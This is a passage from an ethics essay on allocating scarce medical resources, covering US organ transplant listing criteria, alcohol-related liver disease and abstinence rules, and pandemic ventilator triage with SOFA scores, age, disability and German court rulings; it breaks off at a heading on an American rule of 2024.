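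The neighbouring states of New York and New Jersey differ on whether a patient's job can break a tie. Han and Koch (2020) explain in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that New York's 2015 guidelines exclude "status in the community" and give no priority to health workers or first responders. When adult patients have equal medical claims, a lottery decides. Under New Jersey's guidelines, a hospital cleaner could get priority in such a tie because of her job.

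## Organ transplants, social support and blame

American organ allocation ignores a patient's job, so it has no equivalent of New Jersey's tie-breaker for hospital cleaners. A statute, a federal regulation and a set of ethical principles keep social worth out of the ranking of patients on the waiting list, but they have much less control over who gets onto the list.

### A law, a regulation and three principles

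Congress passed the National Organ Transplant Act in October 1984, after controversies over who was getting organs. The act banned the sale of organs and set up the national transplant network, the OPTN. According to Delmonico, it also limits allocation policy to medical criteria. The Final Rule, a regulation that the health department first published in the Federal Register (1998), requires "objective and measurable medical criteria" for ranking patients. A transplant programme can decline an organ for one patient, but it cannot choose another patient to receive it. The offer passes to the next person on the list, who may be at a different hospital.

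The network's ethics committee first adopted its three ethical principles in 1992, according to the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022). Utility means the greatest net benefit to the community, justice means a fair pattern of distribution, and respect for persons mainly means respect for their choices.

The principles rule out counting a recipient's future work and taxes as "benefit to the community", although a literal reading of the phrase would include them and bring back the investment argument for social worth. *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds* (Moorlock, Ives and colleagues, 2015) quotes a passage in which the network refers to a consensus that "certain social aspects of utility should not be taken into account". The network's reasons are that a person's social worth is a matter of opinion and that it may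 be due to good luck in the natural lottery of talents.

The ranking still counts one kind of past conduct, which is living organ donation. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* describes how a committee designing a new points system for lungs proposed a fixed number of points for anyone who had once donated an organ while alive, whatever their other circumstances. Those points are unrelated to prognosis. They reciprocate the donation and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the donor, so a donor with a fraud conviction would get as many as a popular nurse.

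### Getting onto the list

The Final Rule was also meant to standardise listing. Relias Media's *Proposed rule on organ allocation* reproduces the original goal that every centre apply one standard, so that a patient's chance of being listed would depend on medical need and not on the choice of hospital. But programmes were still writing their own criteria in 2021, when the OPTN ethics committee noted that the rule requires listing criteria to be measurable and medical only as far as possible.

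The committee's white paper on non-medical criteria is only advice. The network has not adopted it as policy and does not monitor or enforce it. The committee found that non-medical criteria commonly lack clear standards, vary in how programmes apply them, invite stereotyping and are hidden from patients. It nevertheless asked programmes only not to rely on them exclusively. The OPTN paper discusses seven:

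| Criterion | Why programmes use it | The committee's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life expectancy | A patient who lives longer gets more years from the organ | Acceptable, but age alone should not exclude anyone |
| Injurious behaviour, such as drinking or an unhealthy diet | It may shorten the life of the new organ | Relevant if it is ongoing, untreated and likely to spoil the result |
| Adherence (keeping to a treatment plan) | It makes success more likely | Relevant, but programmes should allow for barriers such as transport |
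| Repeat transplantation | Other people are still waiting for their first organ | Not a sufficient reason to accept or refuse |
| Imprisonment | Programmes fear poor follow-up care | Not a reason to exclude by itself |
| Immigration status | It often goes with financial and social difficulties | Should not decide the matter |
| Social support | Patients need help after surgery | Access to care should not depend on it |

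The committee says prisoner status should not rule anyone out "absent any societal imperative", but its paper does not explain what such an imperative would be. A programme that thought society wanted murderers to go last could use this loophole to judge patients by their worth. Few programmes seem to want to ban prisoners outright. In a 2020 survey of 122 kidney centres, only two considered imprisonment a reason to refuse a transplant, though centres may be stricter in practice than they admit.

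One of the committee's arguments about immigration is also risky. The committee suggests that immigrants are members of society, whatever their legal status, because they take part in it through social ties, work and taxes. This is close to an argument from contribution, and it would do little for a recent arrival too ill to work. The committee's other arguments are safer. Many noncitizens donate organs, and it would be unjust to take organs from a group while excluding that whole group from receiving them. Immigrants are also often among the most disadvantaged, which is a reason to help them whether or not they contribute.

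The paper leaves out ability to pay, which the AMA's 1993 report called perhaps the most widespread criterion of all. The AMA noted that it usually applies when people first try to get care. A patient who cannot pay may therefore never reach the part of the system where wealth is not considered.

Programmes also have an incentive to be cautious. If regulators judge a programme mainly by how its recipients do, accepting a risky patient can hurt its record, while refusing one does not. The committee acknowledged that the performance measures may need to put more emphasis on access before transplant and make better allowance for how ill the recipients were.

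The National Academies report that transplant programmes add poorer patients, patients of colour and women to waiting lists at lower rates. They also cite a 2019 survey in which two-thirds of respondents agreed that the system distributes organs fairly, but about half did not trust it to give poor people and minority patients an equal chance. Both answers could be right, because organs can be distributed fairly among patients on the list even if other patients never get onto it.

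The white paper's 2021 text was still on the network's website in July 2026. Two national changes later that year concerned donors. In October, *Are you an organ donor?* (Stein, 2026) reported that transplant teams are allowed to discuss donation with families who have not yet decided whether to continue life support, which was previously forbidden. In November, *A new policy could help solve the U.S. organ shortage* (Stein, 2026) covered new guidelines for a retrieval procedure that keeps blood flowing through the organs. These changes might increase the supply of organs but do not affect the criteria for joining the list.

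### Social support

Many programmes require candidates to show that friends or family will drive them to appointments, help with their medicines and watch for symptoms. According to the OPTN committee, programmes often want several people to be available for long periods. The requirements vary by programme and organ, and patients may not know what they are.

*Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation* (Mega, Franchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that psychosocial evaluation, which includes social support, has had more influence than the severity of liver failure on which patients with alcohol-related disease get listed for a transplant. That finding covers the whole evaluation, so it doesn't show how much social support counted by itself.

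The evidence that support predicts success is weak. The committee found that studies mostly link support to a better quality of life after the transplant, not to the survival of the organ or patient. It thought selection bias might be one reason. If programmes refuse most people without support, researchers have few such recipients to study, and those few probably had other strengths that persuaded the programme to accept them. The weak evidence therefore doesn't prove that support is irrelevant. But a programme that refuses unsupported patients can't find out how many of them would have done well, just as the Seattle committee couldn't with the candidates it rejected.

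In comments on the draft white paper, the Society for Transplant Social Workers cited international kidney guidelines that found little evidence for treating a lack of social support as an absolute bar to a transplant. The same guidelines still recommend that patients who cannot care for themselves have a support system in place before the operation.

The social support requirement reflects a reasonable concern. Somebody has to get a patient to the clinic after surgery, and if the organ fails, another candidate has gone without it for nothing. But social support is a proxy for whether the patient can get to the clinic and take the right pills. A married man whose wife works nights may find this harder than a single woman who lives across the street from the hospital, although he looks better supported on a form.

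The AMA report proposed two conditions for counting a trait or behaviour against a patient. Reasonable extra efforts to overcome the obstacle must have failed, and the trait must directly and substantially reduce the patient's likelihood of responding to treatment. A programme that refuses someone for living alone, without first trying to arrange transport or a visiting nurse, fails the first condition. On present evidence, it would also have difficulty meeting the second. The OPTN committee similarly recommended assessing the practical tasks directly and helping patients to manage them, which takes money and staff that some programmes may lack.

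The social support requirement is hardest on people who speak little English, have inflexible jobs, or rely on friends, colleagues or distant relatives instead of a spouse. The committee warned that it may widen racial, ethnic, gender and economic disparities. In its comments on the draft, the American Society of Transplantation said that programmes use non-medical criteria to turn away more challenging patients, who are more likely to be poor, isolated or from a minority.

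The dialysis committees in Seattle and Cape Town also favoured married people. A transplant programme that considers whether patients have someone to drive them home can produce the same pattern, even if it doesn't treat marriage itself as a merit.

### "Will drink again" and "deserves less"

Alcohol-related liver disease is the most common reason for joining the liver waiting list in Europe, and since 2022 it has been the second most common in the United States. A programme might hesitate over these patients for two reasons. It may predict that they will drink again and damage the new liver, which is a judgment about medical benefit. Or it may think they deserve a liver less because they ruined the first one, which is the responsibility criterion.

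The two reasons can point to different people. Suppose Paul drank heavily for 20 years, stopped five years ago and is unlikely to start again. Helen has an inherited liver disease, but she began drinking heavily after the diagnosis and has refused treatment for it. Prediction counts against Helen, while blame counts against Paul. The OPTN committee would let a programme consider Helen's drinking and would not let it refuse Paul because of his history alone. (If a language model ranked a drinker last, its answer could likewise rest on either reason.)

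The argument for blame rests on fairness, not social worth. When two people need one liver and only one of them could have avoided needing it, it may seem unfair for the other to die. On this view, a patient who damaged his liver by drinking has forfeited his equal claim, however useful or well liked he is. Some supporters accept that alcoholism is a disease and blame the patient only for failing to seek treatment.

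The AMA report objected that doctors often cannot tell which factors caused an illness or how much each contributed. It also objected that people apply the criterion selectively. Few would put a wealthy heart patient lower on the list because of a stressful career, or deny intensive care to an injured skydiver. The report added that drinking may not be fully voluntary, and that many people never learn what treatment exists or cannot afford it.

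A supporter could answer the charge of selectivity by penalising the skydiver too. That would be consistent, but hospitals would have to investigate every patient's diet, hobbies and working hours. If they investigated only the habits that respectable people dislike, they would be judging social worth rather than responsibility.

The biology makes blame harder to assign. Mega and colleagues put the heritability of alcohol use disorder at about 50 percent, and note that bereavement, separation or unemployment often precedes it. Heritability doesn't show that people have no control, since we hold people responsible for many traits that are partly inherited. But only 10 to 20 percent of heavy drinkers develop cirrhosis, partly because of genetic differences. Of ten people who drank equally recklessly, one or two would develop cirrhosis and face the penalty for conduct all ten shared. A supporter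 could reply that only those who fall ill are asking for a scarce organ. That is true, but luck would still determine which of the ten were penalized.

The penalty is also severe, since losing priority for a liver can mean death. Some patients may really be at fault, but transplant doctors have no reliable way to measure fault and no authority to punish it. Even using blame only to break ties would require them to decide how free a patient was to stop drinking.

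Moorlock and colleagues interviewed 40 transplant staff, patients and members of the public in Britain. Some raised the question of why a patient needed the organ, and many of these thought that people who caused their own illness might be less deserving, but still didn't want this to affect who received an organ. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but it shows that people can think some patients less deserving without wanting hospitals to act on that judgment.

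Blame can still affect decisions after it has been officially rejected. Mega and colleagues describe how it can take the form of a prediction, when staff assume that a drinker will miss appointments or "drink the graft away". Such assumptions sound medical, so they are best tested against what happens to patients.

### Six months without alcohol

For many years, programmes usually required these patients to stop drinking for six months before joining the waiting list. *Steatotic liver disease and liver transplantation* gives two purposes for the rule: to identify patients whose livers might recover without a transplant, and to select patients who were less likely to drink again.

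The first purpose has some support, since livers that improve after a patient stops drinking generally do so within three to six months. But waiting is dangerous. In a Spanish study of 420 patients, 9 percent left the waiting list because they improved and 13 percent because they got worse or died.

The second purpose is harder to defend. Early studies supported it, according to *Alcohol Relapse After Liver Transplantation*, but later studies at several centres found no clear link between length of sobriety and relapse after transplant. Earlier failed attempts to stop drinking may predict relapse better. In one study they roughly tripled the odds of a harmful relapse.

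The rule is most damaging in severe alcohol-related hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver that can kill within months. In 2011 Mathurin and colleagues reported on carefully selected patients who had not responded to drugs and received an early transplant. Six months later, 77 percent of them were alive, compared with 23 percent of matched patients who did not get a transplant. Under a strict six-month rule, about three-quarters of patients like these would have died before they qualified. In a later American study of 147 early recipients at 12 centres, 94 percent survived for one year and 84 percent for three.

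Early recipients seem somewhat more likely to drink again. In a French and Belgian study, 34 percent returned to some drinking, compared with 25 percent after a standard transplant. A programme that refused the whole early group to prevent relapses would have turned away about two people who stayed sober for every one who drank. *Clinical outcomes of early versus standard liver transplantation* pooled 12 studies with 2,323 patients and found no significant difference in deaths (the risk after an early transplant was 0.94 times the risk after a standard one, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 1.22). The risk of any relapse was 1.37 times as high after an early transplant, but the interval of 0.95 to 2.00 includes both no increase and a doubling. The difference became statistically significant in some further analyses.

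The effect of a relapse depends on how much the person drinks. *Alcohol Consumption After Listing for Liver Transplantation* distinguishes a "slip" (a single drink followed by a return to abstinence) from sustained drinking of more than four drinks a day. People with alcohol-related disease are as likely as other recipients to survive five years after surgery. Excessive drinking is associated with lower survival at ten years, but slips may have little effect. A programme that predicts "any alcohol use" is therefore predicting the wrong outcome, because it counts slips together with excessive drinking.

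Practice has changed unevenly. Mega and colleagues write that American programmes have moved decisively away from compulsory abstinence, though with local differences, and that European centres no longer require a fixed period. Mathurin co-wrote the review, so it is not a neutral assessment of his research, but the other studies support its case for early transplants. *Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease in 2026* reports that an expert statement, the Dallas Consensus, supports early transplants for highly selected patients. According to the pooled analysis, six months of abstinence is still the standard requirement at many centres worldwide.

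The good results come from patients who passed strict screening, so they don't show how unselected patients would do. A six-month rule is crude, but everyone can understand it and check whether a programme has followed it. Individual assessment can save someone who would die waiting, but it gives staff more room to act on stigma or a preference for conventional families. Women with alcohol-related disease, especially Hispanic and Asian women, are less likely than men to be listed for a transplant. Scoring tools may help, but the four-question SALT score, which estimates the risk of sustained drinking after a transplant, has been only moderately accurate in new groups of patients. Mega and colleagues want programmes to use structured assessments, treat the addiction, reconsider patients they have refused, and compare listing rates across diseases.

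Many patients are never assessed for a transplant. *Missed Diagnosis in Alcohol‐Related Hepatocellular Carcinoma* cites a finding that doctors referred only 21 percent of eligible patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis to a transplant centre. Mega and colleagues also describe a British study of 799 people who died of alcohol-related liver disease. More than half had no earlier diagnosis, or got one less than six months before they died, although the median patient had been admitted to hospital five times in the previous five years.

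### Medical criteria and moral criteria

Organ policy depends on a distinction between medical criteria, which may count, and moral or social ones, which may not. Moorlock and colleagues argue that this distinction is unsound. Suppose a transplant would give one patient a 90 percent chance of surviving for five years and another a 10 percent chance. Doctors can estimate those chances, but medical evidence cannot show that five-year survival is the outcome to maximise, an assumption built into Britain's liver score. If he survived, the second patient might have a much better quality of life or save many other people.

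They also reject both of the network's reasons for excluding social worth. They think a defensible account of social worth could be as objective as a medical criterion, even though some opinions about it are mere prejudice. And if social worth is partly luck, they argue, so is a good prognosis, since a patient may just be fortunate to have no other illnesses.

The network's work on lungs supports part of their case. An analysis of the old rules found that distance from the donor hospital in effect accounted for 81 percent of a candidate's priority, urgency for 7 percent and survival after the transplant for 3 percent. In 2020 the network asked its lung committee and people in the transplant community how much each factor should count. The community gave survival 19.4 percent of the weight and urgency 17.9 percent, while the committee, in its final exercise, gave them 12.9 and 28.5 percent.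 All these factors have medical or practical justifications, but no clinical trial could determine the right balance between them, which the OPTN paper implicitly accepts by appealing to both utility and equity.

So the network cannot defend excluding social worth by claiming that medical criteria are value-free. The argument from luck also fails, for the reason Moorlock and colleagues give. Their claim that worth could be equally objective is weaker, because researchers can check a survival forecast against outcomes, but not a judgment of worth.

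A better reply appeals to the purpose of transplantation, which many of the people interviewed thought was to restore health, whoever the patient was. This is a moral position, and its supporters would have to defend it against someone who wanted hospitals to produce wider social benefits. But it explains why a 90 percent chance of survival is relevant in a way that a talent for music is not, without pretending that the choice is purely scientific. Moorlock and colleagues themselves favour mainly medical criteria as a general rule, because these balance saving lives, improving lives and treating people equally. They object only to excluding all other criteria in every circumstance.

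Trust matters more for transplants than for most treatments because the public supplies the organs. The National Academies note that deceased donation falls when trust declines, and Delmonico argues that no country can sustain a donation system if the people who donate organs cannot also receive them. If patients were ranked by social worth, people at the bottom would be asked to donate organs but would have little chance of receiving one.

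But trust can also be an argument for moral criteria, since some families may refuse to donate if a liver might go to a drinker. In an extreme case in Britain in 1998, a dead man's relatives agreed to donate his organs only if they went to white patients. The hospital accepted, and the organs went to people who would have been first in line anyway. After an investigation, the Department of Health banned all conditions on organs from dead donors. Since 2010, however, families have been able to request that a relative or close friend receive the organs.

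Moorlock and colleagues think the ban on conditional donation can waste organs. Refusing a conditional donation loses all its benefit, while accepting it may only mean that the organ goes to a patient who gains somewhat less. They acknowledge that the balance would change if conditions became common and people who would have donated unconditionally began to attach them. It would get worse if the excluded groups stopped donating in response.

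## Age, disability and life expectancy in pandemic triage

Even if the purpose of medicine is to restore health, a hospital has to decide how to measure the health it restores. "Medical benefit" can refer to four different quantities:

- Survival to discharge, the chance that the patient leaves hospital alive.
- Survival for a year or so after treatment.
- Remaining life-years, the number of years the patient can expect to live.
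- Quality of life, which usually means those same years weighted by how good they are likely to be. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with a disability might count as 0.6.

Suppose three patients need the same ventilator and will die without it. Ben is 30 and has used a wheelchair since a childhood accident, Amira is 50 and has no disability, and Clara is 76. If they survive, Ben can expect 40 more years, Amira 30 and Clara 10.

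| Quantity | Ben | Amira | Clara | Order of priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survival to discharge | 70% | 60% | 65% | Ben, Clara, Amira |
| Survival for a year | 68% | 59% | 57% | Ben, Amira, Clara |
| Expected life-years | 0.70 × 40 = 28 | 0.60 × 30 = 18 | 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 | Ben, Amira, Clara |
| Quality-adjusted life-years | 28 × 0.6 = 16.8 | 18 × 1 = 18 | 6.5 × 0.8 = 5.2 | Amira, Ben, Clara |

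Amira rises from last place to first, although the ventilator would do the same for her in every row. Clara falls behind her once the hospital counts survival after discharge. Ben stays first until someone counts each year of his life as 0.6 of a year of Amira's. If his injury had also cut his remaining life to 25 years, he would already have fallen behind her on life-years (0.70 × 25 = 17.5).

A doctor can estimate survival to discharge by predicting only whether the treatment will work, but adjusting for quality of life requires someone to grade the life the patient will go back to. That grade is supposed to measure how good the life is for the patient, not the patient's social worth. But it comes closer to a judgment of worth than any other medical criterion, and prejudice about disabled or old people can easily affect it. Most of the disputes over pandemic triage have been about whether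 the line between acceptable and unacceptable criteria should fall there or earlier.

### How a triage protocol works

American states and hospitals have emergency plans called crisis standards of care. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) write in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* that once intensive care is overwhelmed, all of these plans abandon first come, first served and favour the patients most likely to survive. Triage staff compare patients using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). They score each of six systems (lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood and brain) from 0 to 4, based on measurements such as blood pressure and the level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means a worse outlook.

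The plan then sorts patients into tiers by their total points. Under a plan developed in Pennsylvania, patients with fewer than 6 points are in the first tier and those with 12 or more are in the last. In a severe shortage, only patients in the first tier get treatment.

Some plans also take survival beyond discharge into account by lowering the priority of patients with serious long-term illnesses. Suppose a hospital gives 1 to 4 points for the SOFA tier, adds 2 points for an illness likely to kill within five years or 4 for one likely to kill within a year, and treats patients with the lowest totals first. A patient in the first tier with a heart condition likely to kill within five years has 3 points. A patient in the second tier with no such illness has 2 and goes first, even if the heart patient is more likely to leave hospital alive.

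### SOFA and race

Miller and colleagues tested whether the same SOFA score means the same risk of death for Black and white patients. They used records of 111,885 intensive care stays by 95,549 patients at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black patients accounted for 14.9 percent of the stays. The researchers calculated each patient's score around the time of admission, applied the tiers from three influential plans, and checked who died in hospital.

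The median score was 4 in both groups, but Black patients in the first tier were less likely to die than white patients in the same tier:

| Plan | SOFA score for first tier | Deaths in first tier, white patients | Deaths in first tier, Black patients | Black patients' stays ranked too low in a severe shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pennsylvania | 0 to 5 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 15.6% |
| New York | 0 to 7 | 5.1% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
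| Maryland | 0 to 8 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 6.5% |

The kidney score seems to be part of the reason. Black patients have higher average creatinine levels than white patients with equal kidney function, and their odds of death were 9 percent lower than white patients' at the same kidney score. At the same blood score, their odds of death were higher. Black patients in the study were also almost eight years younger on average, which would help them survive, but a smaller difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

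The last column of the table needs more caution. Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, so that the average risk of death above the line was the same across races. They then counted the patients who had moved up. Equal averages don't show that each of these patients was more likely to survive than the white patients treated ahead of them. In Pennsylvania's second tier, 10.9 percent of Black patients and 12.4 percent of white patients died. That difference suggests a real error, but the correction needed is probably less than two points.

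The points for other illnesses widened the gap. Under the Pennsylvania plan, they lowered the patient's priority in 9.6 percent of Black patients' stays and 6.8 percent of white patients' stays. This difference is not necessarily a prediction error, because these illnesses may in fact shorten lives. But a hospital that counts them still passes over more people from a group whose health is worse partly because of hardship.

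Other studies broadly agree. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group, most notably among African American and Hispanic patients. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Miller and colleagues used one of the study's two databases. Both studies used patients from before COVID-19. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* covered 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven system in 2020 and found that Black patients had higher odds than white patients of scoring 6 or more. Those scores would have put more Black patients below Pennsylvania's first tier, but the study doesn't show whether the scores were wrong.

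Adding the patient's age to SOFA could reduce its overestimates of deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a 2025 study of patients on life support, SOFA alone predicted that 13.6 percent of Black patients in the group used to check the results would die. SOFA with age predicted 13.4 percent, and 12.0 percent actually died. For Hispanic patients, adding age lowered the prediction from 13.2 to 11.9 percent, against an actual death rate of 8.9 percent. Age therefore makes triage somewhat fairer to these patients, but the hospital must openly count a trait that another group wants it to ignore.

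Doctors now have an updated score, SOFA-2. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, published in March 2026, found only modest differences in accuracy among patients whose race was recorded. The score slightly underpredicted deaths among women. It was much less accurate for the 14.3 percent of patients whose race was unknown. Of these patients, 14.1 percent died in intensive care, nearly twice the overall rate. A check that excluded patients with no recorded race would have missed the group for which the score was least accurate.

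### The case for counting life-years

Supporters of counting life-years argue that a rescue is worth more when it gives the patient more years of life. Hardly anyone ignores this completely. If two patients have the same chance of leaving hospital, but one has a cancer that will kill her within a fortnight, few doctors would give them equal priority. Ignoring life-years can also mean losing many of them. In the example, choosing Clara over Amira raises the chance of saving a life by 5 percentage points but gives up 11.5 expected years. Over 20 such choices, the hospital could expect to save one more person and lose 230 years of life.

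A second argument, which responds to the charge of discrimination against the old, is that everyone who reaches 76 has already been 30. A rule that favours the young treats people unequally on any one day but can treat them equally over their whole lives, since each person benefits from it when young and is disadvantaged by it when old. This is a good reason to think that age differs morally from race. It doesn't support ranking disabled people lower, because a disability such as cerebral palsy is not a stage of life that everyone goes through.

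The philosopher John Harris objected that anyone who wants to go on living would lose the same thing by dying, the rest of their life, whether that is ten years or forty. Someone who favors saving the most years of life can agree that Clara wants to live as much as Amira does and still think that Amira would lose more. Medical facts can't prove either position.

The practical objection is stronger. A triage officer can seldom predict how long a patient will live and has to rely on averages for similar people. Poor people die younger on average, so a hospital that used detailed averages would rank them lower because they are poor. Broad categories, such as "likely to die within a year" and "likely to live longer", reduce this problem. But a hospital that used them would lose most of the life-years the method was supposed to save, since Amira and Clara would be in the same category.

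### Fair innings

The "fair innings" argument, named after a batter's turn in cricket, leads to similar results for a different reason. On this view, everybody is entitled to a reasonable span of life, perhaps 70 years, so someone who dies at 30 has been cheated of most of it, while someone who dies at 76 has had it all. The health economist Alan Williams defended a version of this view in the 1990s.

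The fair innings argument favours patients who have lived fewer years, while a life-years rule favours those who can expect to live longer. The two usually favour the same person, but they differ when a hospital must choose between a 25-year-old whose inherited disease will leave her 10 more years and a healthy 65-year-old who can expect 20. A life-years rule would put the older patient first, whereas fair innings would put the younger one first because she has lived far fewer years. The fair innings argument can therefore protect disabled people whose lives are likely to be short, which a life-years rule cannot.

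The argument's weak point is its age threshold. A strict cutoff at 70 would give a 69-year-old a strong claim and a 71-year-old almost none, and no fact about human life makes 70 the right cutoff instead of 65 or 80. A sliding scale avoids this abrupt change, but it can let a few years' difference between two middle-aged patients decide who lives. It seems most defensible to use the argument only when the age gap is large, such as between a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old.

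The "complete lives" system that Persad and colleagues proposed shows how an argument about age can turn into one about worth. It gives the highest priority to people between roughly 15 and 40, ahead of infants, even though infants have lived less. One reason they gave was that adolescents have already received years of education and parental care, which an early death would waste. This resembles the investment argument for social worth, except that the return is the young person's own complete life rather than a contribution to society.

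Many people do seem to take age into account. In the survey by Keßler and Krumpal, being 75 rather than 25 lowered a hypothetical patient's chance of getting the ventilator by 28.3 percentage points, and being 50 lowered it by 11.5 points. The effect of being 75 was almost as large as that of a fall in the chance of survival from 80 to 20 percent. The results don't reveal whether respondents were considering years left to live or years already lived, because patients who had lived longer also had fewer years left.

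The Alliance for Aging Research (2023), which advocates for older people, wrote that age alone should not have determined who got a ventilator, because many older adults live well for many more years. This is a good objection to a fixed age limit, but someone could accept that Clara may live well for another ten years and still think that Amira's thirty should count for more.

### What disability advocates object to

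*An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks* (Zhu, Brenna and colleagues, 2022) reports that early in the pandemic, many disability groups rejected quality-of-life judgments, blanket exclusions for particular conditions, and long-term survival as triage criteria. Short-term survival was more controversial.

The objection to using quality of life as a criterion is partly factual. People without disabilities tend to assume that a disabled life is worse than the person living it reports. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that people with quadriplegia after a spinal injury describe themselves as about as happy as before it. Some conditions, such as constant severe pain, do make life worse by the patient's own account, but judging this requires asking the patient, and a patient who needs a ventilator usually cannot answer. Even many supporters of maximising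 benefit don't want to use the criterion in an emergency. According to Keßler and Krumpal, Emanuel and colleagues give it low priority for lack of time and information, and the philosopher Greg Bognar opposes it altogether because nobody can predict how well a person's life will go overall.

The objection to ranking patients by long-term survival is that it penalises disabled people twice. A disability shortens someone's life, and the hospital then uses their shorter life expectancy as a reason not to save them. Supporters of counting life-years can answer that they treat a disabled person like anyone else with the same prognosis. But the rule still predictably puts many disabled people last, and unlike old people, they did not have an earlier time in life when it favoured them.

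Scores for short-term survival can also be wrong for disabled patients. SOFA rates the brain with the Glasgow Coma Scale, a 15-point measure of how well patients open their eyes, speak and move. A man with cerebral palsy who has never been able to speak can lose 4 of the 15 points while fully awake, which adds 2 points to his SOFA score. If his score would otherwise be 5, it becomes 7, and in Pennsylvania he drops from the first tier to the second, even though his speech has nothing to do with whether he will survive pneumonia. Staff can avoid this mistake by comparing him with his usual condition.

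The Clinical Frailty Scale has a similar flaw. It grades people from very fit to terminally ill, largely by how much help they need in daily life. In an 80-year-old, a growing need for help often means the body is failing, whereas a 30-year-old with a stable spinal injury may need the same help for decades. A 2020 draft protocol in Ontario used frailty scores, severe cognitive impairment and inability to perform daily activities as grounds for exclusion, on the theory that such patients had a predicted mortality above 80 percent. According to Zhu and colleagues, the public learned of the draft only through a news article.

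Some activists, including Ari Ne'eman, want doctors to assess patients individually instead of by category. This would help the man with cerebral palsy, but it also gives a hurried doctor more room for prejudice than a score does. Zhu and colleagues go further and want triage to rest on a theory of justice that guarantees everyone the basic capabilities for a flourishing life, such as health, affiliation and play. This is a good argument for including disabled people when officials write the rules, but it gives a triage officer little help in choosing between two patients who both need the same ventilator to have any capabilities at all.

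### Alabama and the complaints of 2020

Alabama's ventilator criteria, written in 2010, allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disability or moderate to severe dementia. In March 2020 disability organisations complained about the criteria to the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A separate complaint concerned Washington State, which told doctors in its guidance to consider a patient's loss of physical ability and cognition.

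Within days, the HHS office warned hospitals not to deny care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life or judgments about a person's relative "worth". It closed the Alabama case on 8 April, after the state agreed to remove the 2010 criteria from its websites and make clear that they no longer applied. Alabama had already adopted newer guidelines, so the old exclusion may never have kept anyone from getting a ventilator during the pandemic, but a hospital looking for the state's rules in March could still have found it.

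An intellectual disability doesn't by itself make a ventilator less likely to work. Unless the state had evidence that these patients would die even on a ventilator, the exclusion is hard to explain except as a judgment that their lives mattered less. Later settlements dealt with subtler criteria. In August 2020, Utah agreed to stop using long-term life expectancy and to let staff adjust patients' scores when a disability distorted them.

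### A British scale for the wrong patients

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, published advice on COVID-19 and critical care on 20 March 2020. It advised hospitals to assess every adult on admission with the Clinical Frailty Scale, and treated a score of 5 or more out of 9 as a reason to question whether intensive care was appropriate. Someone who depended completely on others for washing and dressing would score 7, even if their health was stable.

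Disability groups protested, and lawyers threatened to take NICE to court. On 25 March NICE amended the guidance to say that doctors should not use the frailty scale for younger people, or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism, and should assess them individually instead. Researchers had developed the scale for older people, so the first version was technically wrong as well as unfair. NICE kept the scale for other older patients, for whom there is better evidence that frailty predicts survival.

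### Germany: a duty to protect, and a void law

Nine people brought a complaint to Germany's highest court because parliament had made no rules for triage. They feared that doctors would treat their disabilities as signs of a poor prognosis. Doctors were relying on recommendations from DIVI, an association of intensive-care specialists, but these had no legal force.

In December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a complaint by eight disabled people, ruling in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* that the constitution obliged parliament to protect disabled people from discrimination in triage. The judges accepted a patient's chance of surviving the acute illness as a criterion because it does not involve "appraising the worth of a human life". They objected to using long-term survival as a criterion because it would regularly put disabled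 people last and would aim at "maximising human lifespans as such".

The court therefore accepted only the first of the four quantities, survival of the present illness, as a criterion. It also found that DIVI's recommendations left a risk of discrimination, even though they explicitly ruled out disability as a reason, because the recommendations treated other illnesses and frailty as signs of poor prospects without making it clear enough that only survival of the present illness counted. The court did not condemn frailty scales themselves, and acknowledged that they can make urgent decisions faster and more consistent.

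Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the law allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current, short-term probability of survival, and barred them from considering disability, age or degree of frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The law also prohibited taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

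The ban on reallocation protected disabled patients from losing a ventilator when someone with better prospects arrived. It also gave whoever was admitted first a lasting advantage, which can lead to more deaths if a later patient would benefit far more. Unlike parliament, Keßler and Krumpal's respondents gave no weight to whether a patient was already on the ventilator.

Doctors challenged the law, and the court declared it void in a decision dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November. Two of the eight judges dissented. The majority held that section 5c interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it, because the constitution leaves such rules to the states. Because this lack of power was enough to void the law, the court did not decide whether its content was acceptable, and the ruling does not endorse counting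 age or life-years.

In *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), the Bremen medical association welcomed the decision. Two doctors from its region were among the complainants. The German Disability Council, in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025), feared that a patient's protection would depend on where they live. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules. The duty from 2021 still applies, and the Library of Congress notes that each state could pass a law like section 5c. The federal parliament might also be able to act through the law on contracts between doctors and patients.

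### The American rule of 2024

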